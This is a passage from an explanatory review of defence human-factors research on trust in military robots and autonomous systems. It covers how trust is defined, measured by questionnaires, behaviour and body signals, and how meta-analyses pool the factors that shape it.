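# Trust in Military Robots and Autonomous Systems: How Defence Research Measures It and Designs for It

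## What defence researchers mean by trust, and why they study it

Research on trust in military robots is a branch of human factors, the applied science of how people work with machines. Researchers study when soldiers, pilots and medics will leave part of a dangerous job to a machine, whether the machine performs well enough to justify it, and what designers and trainers can do when people rely on a machine more or less than its performance warrants. Defence laboratories in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and elsewhere do this research.

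Much of what defence researchers know about trust comes from older work on automation, such as autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, which carry out actions their makers specified in advance. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed into it, which makes it useful where people cannot easily go but harder for the people working with it to predict. The systems researchers study include ground robots that carry a squad's load, drones that fly with a crewed fighter, and software that only recommends a course of action.

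Armed forces often use the term "human-machine team" for people and autonomous systems that share a task and depend on each other to complete it. The operator is the person who supervises, directs or works beside the machine. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology office, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) suggest that "interaction" or "use" might describe the relationship better than "team", which normally implies solidarity among its members.

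### The basic terms, with one scout robot

An infantry squad leader outside a building in a contested town might send in a small tracked robot with a camera and a heat sensor. If her tablet shows the word "clear" a few minutes later, she can either lead her squad inside or send two soldiers to look first.

When a squad leader uses a robot to search a building, her trust is her attitude to the robot at that moment. The usual definition comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of writing on trust by psychologists, sociologists and engineers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because if the squad leader could see into every room herself, she would not need the robot's report, and if the building were a training mock-up, a wrong report would do her little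 harm.

Trustworthiness is how well the robot actually performs, regardless of how the soldier using it feels about it. Suppose, for illustration, that it assesses 95 out of 100 buildings correctly on a clear day and 70 out of 100 when there is smoke. Those figures describe its trustworthiness.

Reliance is a behaviour. A squad leader relies on the robot when she sends it in place of two soldiers, or when she leads the squad in based on its report. Compliance means following a particular recommendation or alarm. If the robot flags a figure behind a door on the second floor and advises waiting, she complies by waiting.

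Lee and See separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action. They use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The squad leader has seen the robot find a hidden gunman (a belief), so she thinks well of it (an attitude) and means to use it at the next building (an intention). But when the squad gets there it is under fire and nobody has time to unpack the robot, so she does not rely on it even though she trusts it. Another leader distrusts the robot but has no soldiers to spare, so he sends it in anyway. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill can also make reliance differ from trust. A log of how often soldiers used a robot is therefore weak evidence of how much they trusted it.

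Some researchers place trust further along that chain. The standard definition in management research, from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one may be unable to monitor or control. This makes trust an intention rather than an attitude, as it is for Lee and See. In the model in *Trust Us*, a person forms the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. So the squad leader may think equally well of the robot on two nights, but rely on its report and enter only on the night when she expects nobody inside to be armed. Lee and See's definition still requires a situation in which the person could be harmed, but it separates her opinion of the robot from her judgement of how risky it is to act on that opinion, so an experimenter can measure each one.

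Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. If a robot is right 19 times in 20 on a clear day but less often in smoke, a leader who always expects 19 in 20 has calibrated trust on the clear day and overtrusts the robot in smoke. A leader who once saw the robot miss a man, and now ignores it in all conditions, undertrusts it. Lee and See call this "distrust".

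They also described two finer aspects of trust that can go wrong, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when performance changes. If the robot's accuracy falls from 95 to 70 per cent and the leader's confidence slips only from 95 to 90 per cent, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether her trust attaches to the right part of the machine. She might reasonably trust the robot's driving but doubt its heat sensor. To trust the robot appropriately, she needs to know what it is for (finding people but not tripwires, for example), how it works and how well it has been performing.

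In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the resulting failures misuse, which is inappropriate reliance on automation, and disuse, which is the rejection of automation that could have helped. Lee and See gave a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

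Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. In *Trusted Partners*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them. For example, a robot sends no warning, and nobody in the squad notices the fresh boot prints at the door. In an error of commission, people follow a machine that is wrong. For example, the squad goes in after the robot reports "clear", even though a sentry has just seen movement at a window. Konaev and colleagues also use "automation bias" to mean overtrust in general. The narrower sense is useful because a leader under fire may skip the check even if she knows roughly how often the robot is wrong.

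### Why armed forces treat trust as their problem

If soldiers leave a scout robot in the truck, the army has paid for a machine that protects nobody, because two soldiers still have to go through the door. Using robots could keep many soldiers out of danger. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, that supply convoys would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than they do now if soldiers rode in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks followed. That reduction is possible only if the soldiers in the lead truck are prepared to use the trucks behind them.

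Relying too much on a machine can get the wrong people killed. A squad may lose its own members if it enters a building that the machine has wrongly reported as clear. If the machine wrongly identifies people as hostile, the squad may kill a family sheltering in a cellar or forces on its own side, as US Patriot missile batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Armed forces have strong reasons to field more of these machines. Rickli and colleagues note that modern war uses up equipment quickly (Ukraine was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month in 2023), which pushes armies towards large numbers of cheap, expendable systems. Autonomy helps a machine survive when communications fail, could speed up operations, and spares soldiers some of the mental load of steering several robots at once. But Rickli and colleagues also judged AI-enabled systems still brittle, liable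 to surprising failures and open to deception by an enemy, so people have to stay involved. Armies therefore need operators who will use the machine when it works and stop it when it doesn't, and trust affects both decisions.

The best-known official statement of the problem comes from the Defense Science Board (2016), a federal committee that gives the US Department of Defense independent advice. The board called trust "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy". It said designers must build any autonomous system to perform its missions in a trustworthy way. They must also build it so that people in the field can easily tell whether it is working reliably and within the limits of its competence, and can act if it is not. For the scout robot, the first requirement concerns how often "clear" is true, and the second concerns whether the squad leader can see that smoke has blinded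 the camera.

The board thought this was harder for soldiers than for companies. A warehouse operator can lay out the floor to suit the robots, hand difficult cases to people, and assume that nobody is trying to make the machines fail, but a commander often can't do any of these things.

The board then listed what gets in the way of trust even when a machine is well made:

- The machine may sense and reason differently from its human teammates. A robot that works from heat and a soldier who works from sight can form different pictures of the same room.
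- It may not detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed.
- Its teammates may be unable to see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next, step in to correct it, or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards.
- The machine and the person may be pursuing different goals. The board's example was a group of airliner accidents in the 1990s in which, for instance, the crew was trying to stay on the approach to the runway while the flight computer was executing a go-around.
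- The interface may be too slow for the situation.
- A machine that learns will change after its testers have approved it.

For the last of these, the board suggested giving operators a record of the machine's training and experience, like the service history and rank that come with a new soldier. It also recommended that people and machines rehearse missions together.

The board based these conclusions on briefings rather than its own experiments, and its advice is not official policy. It wanted the Pentagon to speed up its use of autonomy, and it warned that without trust, commanders would use autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions they could carry out no other way. In the same passage, it warned that overtrust and undertrust both lead to misapplication. Wider adoption and accurate trust are different goals, though, and can conflict, because anything that makes soldiers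 trust a robot more will tend to increase its use, whether or not the robot works well.

### How much American research is about trust

The Pentagon's research plans mention trust less often than one would expect if trust is core. Konaev and colleagues looked at the public budget documents of the Army, Air Force, Navy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for the 2020 fiscal year, covering basic, applied and advanced research. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 percent) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (about 4 percent).

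They gave two explanations. The first was that technology had advanced faster than the research. Psychologists had written a great deal about trust in automation that follows fixed rules, but far less about trust in machines that learn. The second was that trust is abstract and hard to measure, so laboratories preferred to work on properties an engineer can specify, such as reliability or the ability to explain a decision. Defence engineers call this building trust into the system. In the convoy example, it means giving the truck a function that lets the soldier ask what the truck will do if it meets an obstacle, and testing that function like any other part.

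Konaev and colleagues acknowledged that a word count is a crude measure. Many of the descriptions that never mentioned trust did mention robustness, transparency or assurance, which bear on it. The count is better evidence of how research managers describe their work than of how much of it concerns trust. Their objection to the engineering approach does not depend on the count. Features that produce well-matched trust in one crew may not do so in the next, because people differ in age, experience and how they behave under stress. Citing Heather Roff and David Danks, Konaev and colleagues added that a machine's ability to adapt may itself undermine trust, since soldiers cannot easily learn what to expect from a weapon whose behaviour keeps changing.

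### The main programmes

Some programmes study trust explicitly, or study the display and explanation features meant to support it. Konaev and colleagues describe several run by the Pentagon, the Army Research Laboratory and DARPA. The Air Force Research Laboratory set the Air Force's direction in a strategy that Hendrickson (2019) summarises in *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams*. The Air Force also solicited trust research in 2015. In Europe, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, work on the same questions.

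NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel approaches AI-based systems through "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep effective authority over what these systems do. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a research group under the panel found wide agreement that such control is necessary, but much less agreement on what it involves. A related NATO meeting in Amsterdam included *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper on monitoring the performance of teams in which several people control several drones.

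| Sponsor and programme | Documented work | Machine studied | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative | Studies published by 2021 | Simulated robotic mule that accompanies a squad on foot | Find out how the information a robot displays changes people's view of it |
| Army Research Laboratory | Trust reviews in 2011 and 2014; driving study by 2021 | Robots, automation and self-driving vehicles | Identify what influences trust, and how soldiers differ in it |
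| Air Force Research Laboratory, autonomy strategy | 2014 | Autonomous systems in general | Move from machines as tools to machines as peers, with a shared language |
| DARPA, Explainable Artificial Intelligence | Active in early 2021 | Machine-learning systems | Build models and interfaces that explain their output, and study what makes an explanation work |
| DARPA, Squad X | Experiments in early 2019 | Ground and air vehicles that scout for infantry | Improve a squad's awareness and decisions in hostile places |
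| DARPA, Air Combat Evolution | Active in early 2021 | AI pilots in air-to-air combat | Increase pilots' trust in autonomous systems |
| NATO, Human Factors and Medicine panel | Amsterdam meeting in 2024 | AI-based systems, including groups of drones | Clarify what meaningful human control requires |

These dates mark documented work, and they do not establish that any of the programmes is still running in 2026.

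The aims in the last column differ. DARPA wanted Air Combat Evolution to raise trust, and CSET quotes the programme's manager as saying that its simulated dogfight contest was "all about increasing trust in AI", regardless of who won. Konaev and colleagues want trust that is appropriate to the machine, which will sometimes mean less trust. Hendrickson argues that more efficient teams need more trust, but that personnel must also keep a certain level of distrust. She bases the need for distrust on a warning in the Army Research Laboratory's 2014 review that an operator who trusts too much grows complacent and stops checking the machine's suggestions against other information.

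## How trust is measured: questionnaires, behaviour and body signals

A laboratory has to measure soldiers' trust in a machine before it tries to raise that trust or match it to what the machine can do. Trust is an attitude, which researchers cannot observe directly, so they ask people about it, watch what they do with the machine, or record signals from their eyes, heart and skin. These methods fail in different ways, and their results often disagree.

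### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire came out of work for the US Air Force. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust, and they wanted to start from what people mean by the word. Most researchers cite the 2000 journal version of this work.

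Jian and colleagues began with seven graduate students of linguistics or English, who described trust and distrust in writing and marked which of 138 words were related to trust. After additions and deletions, 96 words remained. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people compared words from a shorter list of 30, two at a time, and rated how similar they were. Only ten of these people had machines in mind, while the others were thinking about trust between people or trust in general. The researchers used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group the words that people found similar, and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups. "Cruel" and "harm", for example, led to a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome.

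A person rates each of the 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers reverse the five distrust scores, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then add up or average all 12.

This scoring makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought they had shown this with a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The more closely people related a word to trust, the less closely others related it to distrust (r was about −0.95). But these were ratings of words, and people may answer differently about a machine they have just used. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 completed forms from six US Army studies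 in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulation. The answers fell into two related but distinct groups, trust and distrust.

A squad leader might be confident that her scout robot will find a gunman and still be wary of it, because it once stalled in a doorway. A single average hides this mix of trust and distrust. Someone who answers 7 to every statement expresses the most trust and the most distrust possible, but once the distrust answers are reversed for scoring, the average is 4.5, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The wording and order of the statements could also explain why they form two groups. People may answer negatively worded statements in a similar way whatever the statements are about, and the five distrust statements all come first on the form.

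Wright and colleagues also had to discard 101 of their original 604 forms, 95 of them from one study. Some were incomplete, and stand-ins for missing participants had filled in others. Some people gave the same answer to all 12 statements, contradicted themselves or finished in under six seconds. Participants in these studies filled in the same form after every trial, which may have contributed to some of these problems.

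The scale has other faults. In the Army data, answers to "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, so one of the two adds very little. "I am familiar with the system" fitted poorly with the other items, which is unsurprising, since people can be familiar with a machine they don't trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original form skews answers towards positive ratings. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University noted that the developers had tested words, but that it was unclear whether anyone had tested the final statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and wanted later experiments to check that ratings fall, and that people rely on a machine less, as its performance gets worse.

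Kristin Schaefer built her Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for "human-robot interaction") in a more conventional way, described in *Measuring Trust in Human Robot Interactions* (Schaefer, 2016). She collected possible items from a review of over 700 articles, narrowed the list statistically, then checked the content of the remaining items and tested them on tasks. The full scale has 40 items and the short version 14. Most items ask what percentage of the time a robot will do something, such as "act consistently", so the answers are in roughly the same units as the robot's performance. If a squad leader answers 95 per cent and the robot manages 70 per cent in smoke, the gap is an estimate of her overtrust.

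Some of Schaefer's items do not apply to every machine. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used the short version in a simulated search for survivors by a group of robots, and let their 51 participants mark items as not applicable. They averaged the remaining items and recorded trust as 50 per cent for anyone who marked all 14 as not applicable. This means that a participant who found none of the questions relevant was scored as having moderate trust.

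The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by the psychologists Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, separates trust in a machine's abilities from trust in its moral character. In the first version, people rate how well 16 words or short phrases describe the machine, or answer that a word does not fit. Eight concern reliability and capability, and the other eight concern sincerity and ethics. The moral words may be pointless for a robot that carries a squad's load. They are more relevant to software that recommends which casualty to treat first, because a medic could think it competent and still object to its priorities.

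The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), by contrast, leaves out words such as "deceptive" that attribute intentions to a machine. It comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government, and was published by Wojton, Porter, Lane and colleagues in 2020. Four of its nine statements are about whether people understand the system, and five are about whether it performs well. The four on understanding measure only whether people believe they understand the system. A squad leader can sincerely agree that she knows her robot's limitations without knowing that its camera cannot see through smoke.

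| Questionnaire | Items | Answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' scale | 12 | 1 to 7 | "I am wary of the system" |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40, or 14 in the short version | 0 to 100 per cent | Percentage of the time the robot will "act consistently" |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, first version | 16 | 0 to 7, or "does not fit" | "Sincere" |
| TOAST | 9 | 1 to 7 | "I understand the system's limitations" |

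None of these four was written for weapons. The US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, thought general questions would miss what matters to soldiers in battle, so it tried to write its own questionnaire. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre consulted experienced soldiers at West Point and then collected answers and other data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live firing. The questions let soldiers choose between an AI and a human "battle buddy" for jobs such as giving covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision.

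The answers did not fit together as measures of a single attitude. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, found four groups: questions about following the mission plan, questions about negligence or danger, questions comparing the device with a soldier, and positive questions about trust. The last group ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Their result suggests that realistic military wording is not enough to make a questionnaire valid.

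Scores from even a well-made questionnaire are hard to interpret. It is difficult to tell, for example, whether a soldier who scores 5 out of 7 trusts a system too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what scores mean on a civilian questionnaire about people's tendency to trust technology. They showed 938 people short videos about police facial recognition or biometric payments. Participants filled in the questionnaire and picked one of seven descriptions of their trust, from complete trust to complete distrust. Scores differed reliably between the descriptions only after the researchers merged the seven into four.

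Beltrão and colleagues suggest that the lowest scores point to undertrust and the highest to possible overtrust, but they stress that context matters. For a military machine, that context includes how well it performs, because a score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated.

A form that a squad leader fills in after a mission records her overall impression but may miss the moment when she stopped trusting the robot. Williams and colleagues therefore had participants report changes in their trust during the search. Each report raised or lowered the participant's trust rating by 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds went by without one. This gives a continuous record, but Williams and colleagues warn that frequent or demanding self-reports can disrupt the task. Pausing would also be impossible under fire. Because the researchers fixed each step at 5 points, a participant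 whose trust collapsed after one bad failure would have had to press the button many times to show it.

### What people do with the machine

Researchers can avoid these problems by recording behaviour. They count how often operators follow a recommendation, check it against other evidence or override it. They can also record delegation, where an operator hands a whole decision to the machine. Researchers have done this in experiments on battlefield triage. Operators can't exaggerate their trust as easily through their behaviour as they can on a form, and recording behaviour need not interrupt them.

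The simplest behavioural score is the compliance rate, the share of a machine's recommendations that an operator follows. A compliance rate close to the machine's accuracy does not show that trust is well calibrated, because the rate combines right and wrong recommendations. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and an operator follows 76 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Her compliance rate is 88 per cent, close to the machine's accuracy of 80 per cent, but she has accepted 60 per cent of its errors.

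Other operators could have the same compliance rate and do much better or worse. The table below assumes each recommendation is a choice between two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision.

| Operator | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Compliance rate | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator above | 76 | 12 | 88% | 84 |
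| A better judge | 80 | 8 | 88% | 92 |
| A worse judge | 68 | 20 | 88% | 68 |

Someone who followed every recommendation would make 80 right decisions. The first operator makes 84, because she catches eight errors but also rejects four good recommendations. The worst judge in the table would do better by following every recommendation. Researchers can see these differences only if they report compliance with right and wrong recommendations separately.

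In a laboratory, researchers can easily tell whether a system's recommendation was right, because the experimenter decides which ones are wrong. In the field, people may never find out. If a robot reports an armed man in a building and the squad avoids that building, nobody learns whether he was there.

Separate rates still measure behaviour, which can differ from trust when there is too little time or too few soldiers. Checking is also ambiguous, because a soldier may check a machine out of distrust, or may trust it and check out of careful habit when there is time.

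IDA tested whether the TOAST questionnaire predicts what people do. For *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) recruited people online and analysed data from 294 of them. Participants imagined that they worked in a factory, where they had to send full cartridges to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. They could sort each item by hand or leave it to a simulated AI called Helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for half the participants and 60 per cent for the rest.

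In the first part, participants decided for each item whether to let Helper sort it, and sorting by hand added a one-second delay. In the second part, they had to commit to either Helper or themselves for four items at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error. They filled in TOAST at the start, between the two parts and at the end.

TOAST scores did respond to performance. After the first part, they fell among people with the 60 per cent Helper and held steady among people with the 90 per cent version. After the second part, they fell in both groups. But the final scores had almost no relation to the researchers' measure of reliance (r = −0.03).

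This result is weaker evidence against TOAST than it seems. Porter and Fealing compared the scores with a slope that describes how a person's choices changed as the penalty rose, not with how often that person used Helper. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, despite their opposite reliance. The penalties also had little effect on choices, since between 56 and 69 per cent of people sorted by hand whatever the penalty. Participants could win at most a dollar in bonuses, so they had little to lose, whereas trust in Lee and See's sense requires that a person could be harmed. The study provides no evidence that TOAST can predict a soldier's reliance, but does not rule it out.

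### Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance

Body signals appeal to defence researchers because sensors can record them second by second without the operator having to answer questions. If a computer could estimate trust from these signals, a cockpit display might show a pilot more information as soon as the pilot began to trust the machine too much.

An eye tracker records where people look and for how long. Researchers often treat more monitoring as a sign of less trust, because an operator who keeps looking back at a robot's camera feed may be checking up on the robot. But the operator may also look because the feed is useful or because something on the screen is moving. Researchers have tracked pilots' gaze in real aircraft as well as in simulators.

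Skin-conductance sensors pass a tiny current across the skin, and sweat lets more of it through. Analysts score slow changes in the overall level and the short peaks that follow particular events. Heart sensors on the wrist usually shine light into the skin and detect the pulse from changes in blood volume. Analysts use the pulse to calculate heart rate and heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between beats varies. This variability tends to fall when people are under stress or mental strain.

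These signals all respond to effort, fear, surprise and physical movement. A soldier's pulse may jump because the robot has failed or because somebody has fired at her. Researchers therefore need another measure to identify which readings go with trust, and they usually use self-reports. Gibbs and colleagues, for example, used people's own trust ratings during a simulated search and rescue to train a model that estimated trust from their gaze. Such a model can estimate trust without interrupting anybody, but it can't be more accurate than the ratings it was trained on, except by luck. When the two disagree, researchers have no independent way to decide which is right.

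### Combining the measures

Each kind of measure has different faults, so it makes sense to use several at once. In *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Krausman and colleagues (2022) at the Army Research Laboratory proposed a toolkit that combines questionnaires, records of behaviour, team communication and physiological signals. They designed it for teams of several people and several machines, where one operator's score may be a poor guide to how far the whole team trusts its robots. The toolkit is conceptual and does not include a formula for combining these data into one number.

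A single trust score would hide some of the most useful information. Suppose a squad leader gives her robot a high rating but sends a soldier to check every room it reports as clear. She may have rated the robot highly to be polite, her orders may require the check, or she may trust the robot and still think a second look is worth the time. Recordings of what she tells her squad could help distinguish between these explanations.

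Mezzacappa and colleagues tried something like this with real soldiers. They spent a month with units training with armed drones and other new systems, and followed them through planning, mock battles and the reviews afterwards. They filmed with cameras on operators' uniforms and on tripods, recorded audio from commanders and operators, and held group discussions. At the live-fire event they planned to compare groups of soldiers whose drones succeeded at different rates, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. A four-legged armed robot also malfunctioned, so only four of the six soldiers assigned to it finished a round of practice. This setting is much more realistic than a factory game on a website, but the researchers have less control over it. Hours of video also take a long time to analyse, and the team was still working through the recordings when the paper was published.

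### A test with uncrewed wingmen

A simulator offers more control than a field exercise and more realism than a web page. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used one to test a questionnaire, a continuous rating, behaviour and body signals together. Participants sat in an F-16 cockpit simulator and directed four collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed aircraft designed to fly with a crewed fighter and take orders from it. Both researchers work for CAE USA, which paid for the study and is part of a company that makes flight simulators. The continuous rating they set out to validate also came from their own earlier research, so they had an interest in finding that it worked.

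Of the 28 participants, 14 were military pilots, with about 1,600 flight hours on average. The other 14 had almost no flying experience. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences. In each mission, they had to classify five contacts as real targets or decoys. A tablet in the cockpit combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent, and participants were to treat a score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from individual aircraft to check the combined score. After each decision, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

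The experimenters controlled how often the scores were right. According to the paper's text, the first three scores in mission 1 were wrong and the last two right, all five were right in mission 2, the first three were right and the last two wrong in mission 3, and all five were wrong in mission 4. The paper's table of missions instead lists every score in mission 3 as wrong and a mixture in mission 4. The results fit the text much better, so the table is probably mistaken. In missions 1 and 2, some fishing boats also turned hostile and participants had to steer around them, which was meant to increase their workload.

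Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet as often as they liked, and the rating panel blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin call this rating the Continuous Online Numerical Score. For much of the analysis, they gave more weight to ratings made soon after a message about whether a decision had been right. After each mission, participants also filled in a version of Schaefer's questionnaire and another on workload.

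Trust clearly followed the machine's performance. It averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where most recommendations were good, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, where most were bad. This large difference, on a scale that spans four points, shows that people notice when a machine repeatedly gives bad recommendations, at least if someone tells them each time. The weighting probably increased the difference, because it favoured ratings people gave just after hearing that a recommendation was bad. In combat, a pilot may wait much longer to learn that he has attacked a decoy.

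Scielzo and Lin also concluded that the start of a mission anchors trust, because mission 3, which began well, earned higher ratings than mission 1, which began badly. But mission 3 also had three good recommendations, compared with two in mission 1, so the higher ratings could be due to first impressions, overall accuracy or both.

The continuous rating correlated with the questionnaire at r = 0.59, which Scielzo and Lin took as evidence that the two measure the same thing. But they calculated this correlation from 82 pairs of scores from 28 people over several missions, pooling good missions with bad ones. If bad recommendations lower both measures, the pooled scores will correlate even if, within the same mission, people who give high ratings on the tablet are no more likely than others to score high on the questionnaire.

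A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The difference between good and bad missions accounts for about 46 per cent of the variation in the continuous rating, equivalent to a correlation of 0.68 between the rating and mission type. Scielzo and Lin do not report the same figure for the questionnaire. If questionnaire scores differed just as strongly between good and bad missions, mission type alone would produce a correlation of 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.46, between the two measures. The overall correlation of 0.59 would then require a correlation of only about 0.24 among missions of the same type. If the questionnaire scores differed less strongly, the correlation among missions of the same type would be higher than 0.24. Separate correlations for each mission would have shown how closely the two measures agree once mission type is removed.

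Questionnaire scores also correlated with how accurately people identified contacts (r = 0.41) and how often they followed recommendations (r = 0.48). Better recommendations in the good missions led people to trust the machine more, follow it more often and get more answers right, so these correlations can't show that trust improved performance. The overall compliance figure has the same weakness as the 88 per cent in the earlier example, because it includes both mission 2, where following the tablet was always right, and mission 4, where it was always wrong.

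The continuous rating had no significant relation to either performance measure. This is odd, because the rating and both measures rose in the good missions, so pooling the data should have made them look related. The paper's discussion section still describes the rating as related to performance, which its results do not support.

Scielzo and Lin found a weak effect of workload, and only in mission 1, where people who reported more workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer contacts correctly. They suspected that avoiding the boats had not been hard enough. Pilots were more inclined than the other participants to trust technology in general, scoring 3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point questionnaire. The pilots were 50 years old on average and the others 33, so flying experience or age could explain the difference.

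Most of the body-signal recording failed because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wrist sensors' wireless signal and the experimenters made mistakes. They lost the skin-conductance data and had usable heart data only for pilots. They converted the heart rates to logarithms and subtracted each pilot's own average, then compared the 30 seconds before and after each message about a decision with the rest of the mission. The mean was −0.03 around the messages and −0.01 at other times, with standard deviations (the typical spread of the readings) of 0.28 and 0.27.

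Scielzo and Lin report this difference as statistically significant, but it is tiny. Dividing the gap of 0.02 by the typical spread gives an effect size, d, of about 0.07, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. If someone picked one reading from around a message and one from another time, the first would be lower about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. A sensor produces so many readings that even a difference of this size can pass a significance test, especially if the test treats repeated readings from one pilot as independent. The study also compared moments with news to moments without it. To connect heart rate with trust, the researchers would have had to compare moments when pilots trusted the aircraft with moments when they did not.

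## Which features of the machine, the person and the situation affect trust

Despite their faults, questionnaires supply most of the evidence about what makes people trust a machine more or less. Individual studies often disagree, so researchers average their results using a statistical method called meta-analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known one on robots, and was carried out under a contract with the US Army Research Laboratory.

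### Pooling the studies

In a meta-analysis, researchers first convert each study's result into an effect size so that they can compare studies that used different questionnaires. If a study measured how two things vary together, the effect size is a correlation, r. If it compared two groups, the effect size is d, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If people rate a reliable robot 5.0 on average and an unreliable one 4.3, with a typical spread of 1 point, d is 0.7. The researchers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones. They also check whether the results differ by more than chance would produce, because an average can hide real differences between studies.

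Hancock and colleagues started with 168 articles and dropped 78 about trust in something other than a robot, 42 that reported no data, and 29 that did not measure trust as an outcome or left out necessary statistics. That left 19. The journal version, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), instead gives 29 as the number of empirical studies they collected. Both versions report the same final analysis, in which 10 studies supplied 69 correlations and 11 supplied 47 comparisons between groups, with some studies supplying both.

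The researchers sorted the factors into three groups: the robot, the person, and the environment, which covers the task, the team and the culture people work in. They split the robot's features into performance and other attributes, such as appearance and personality.

| Factors | Average r (studies) | Share of variance | Average d (studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (10) | 7% | 0.71 (11) |
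| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 6% | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (5) | 12% | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot: other attributes | 0.03 (5) | under 1% | 0.47 (8) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | 1% | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 1% | 0.47 (5) |

Squaring r gives the share of variance, the proportion of the variation in trust that goes along with variation in the other factor. For robot performance, 0.34 × 0.34 is about 0.12, so about 88 per cent of the variation in trust has other sources, including measurement error. If trust and performance both follow a normal distribution, someone who works with a better-than-average robot has about a 61 per cent chance of trusting it more than the average person does, compared with 50 per cent if trust and performance were unrelated.

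With groups of equal size, the d of 0.71 for performance corresponds to an r of about 0.33, so the two analyses agree closely on performance. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-trust group would give the higher rating about 69 per cent of the time.

Hancock and colleagues concluded that a robot's performance influences trust the most. They found little evidence that the person's characteristics matter, but they blamed this on a shortage of studies and warned readers not to treat those characteristics as unimportant. The averages also combine very different results, since chance differences between samples could account for only a few per cent of the variation among the performance correlations.

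Three years later the Army Research Laboratory published *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, in which Schaefer, Billings and colleagues reviewed trust in automation in general and set out to compare that wider evidence with the robot findings. Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) then published a journal article with the same main title, which pooled 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16.

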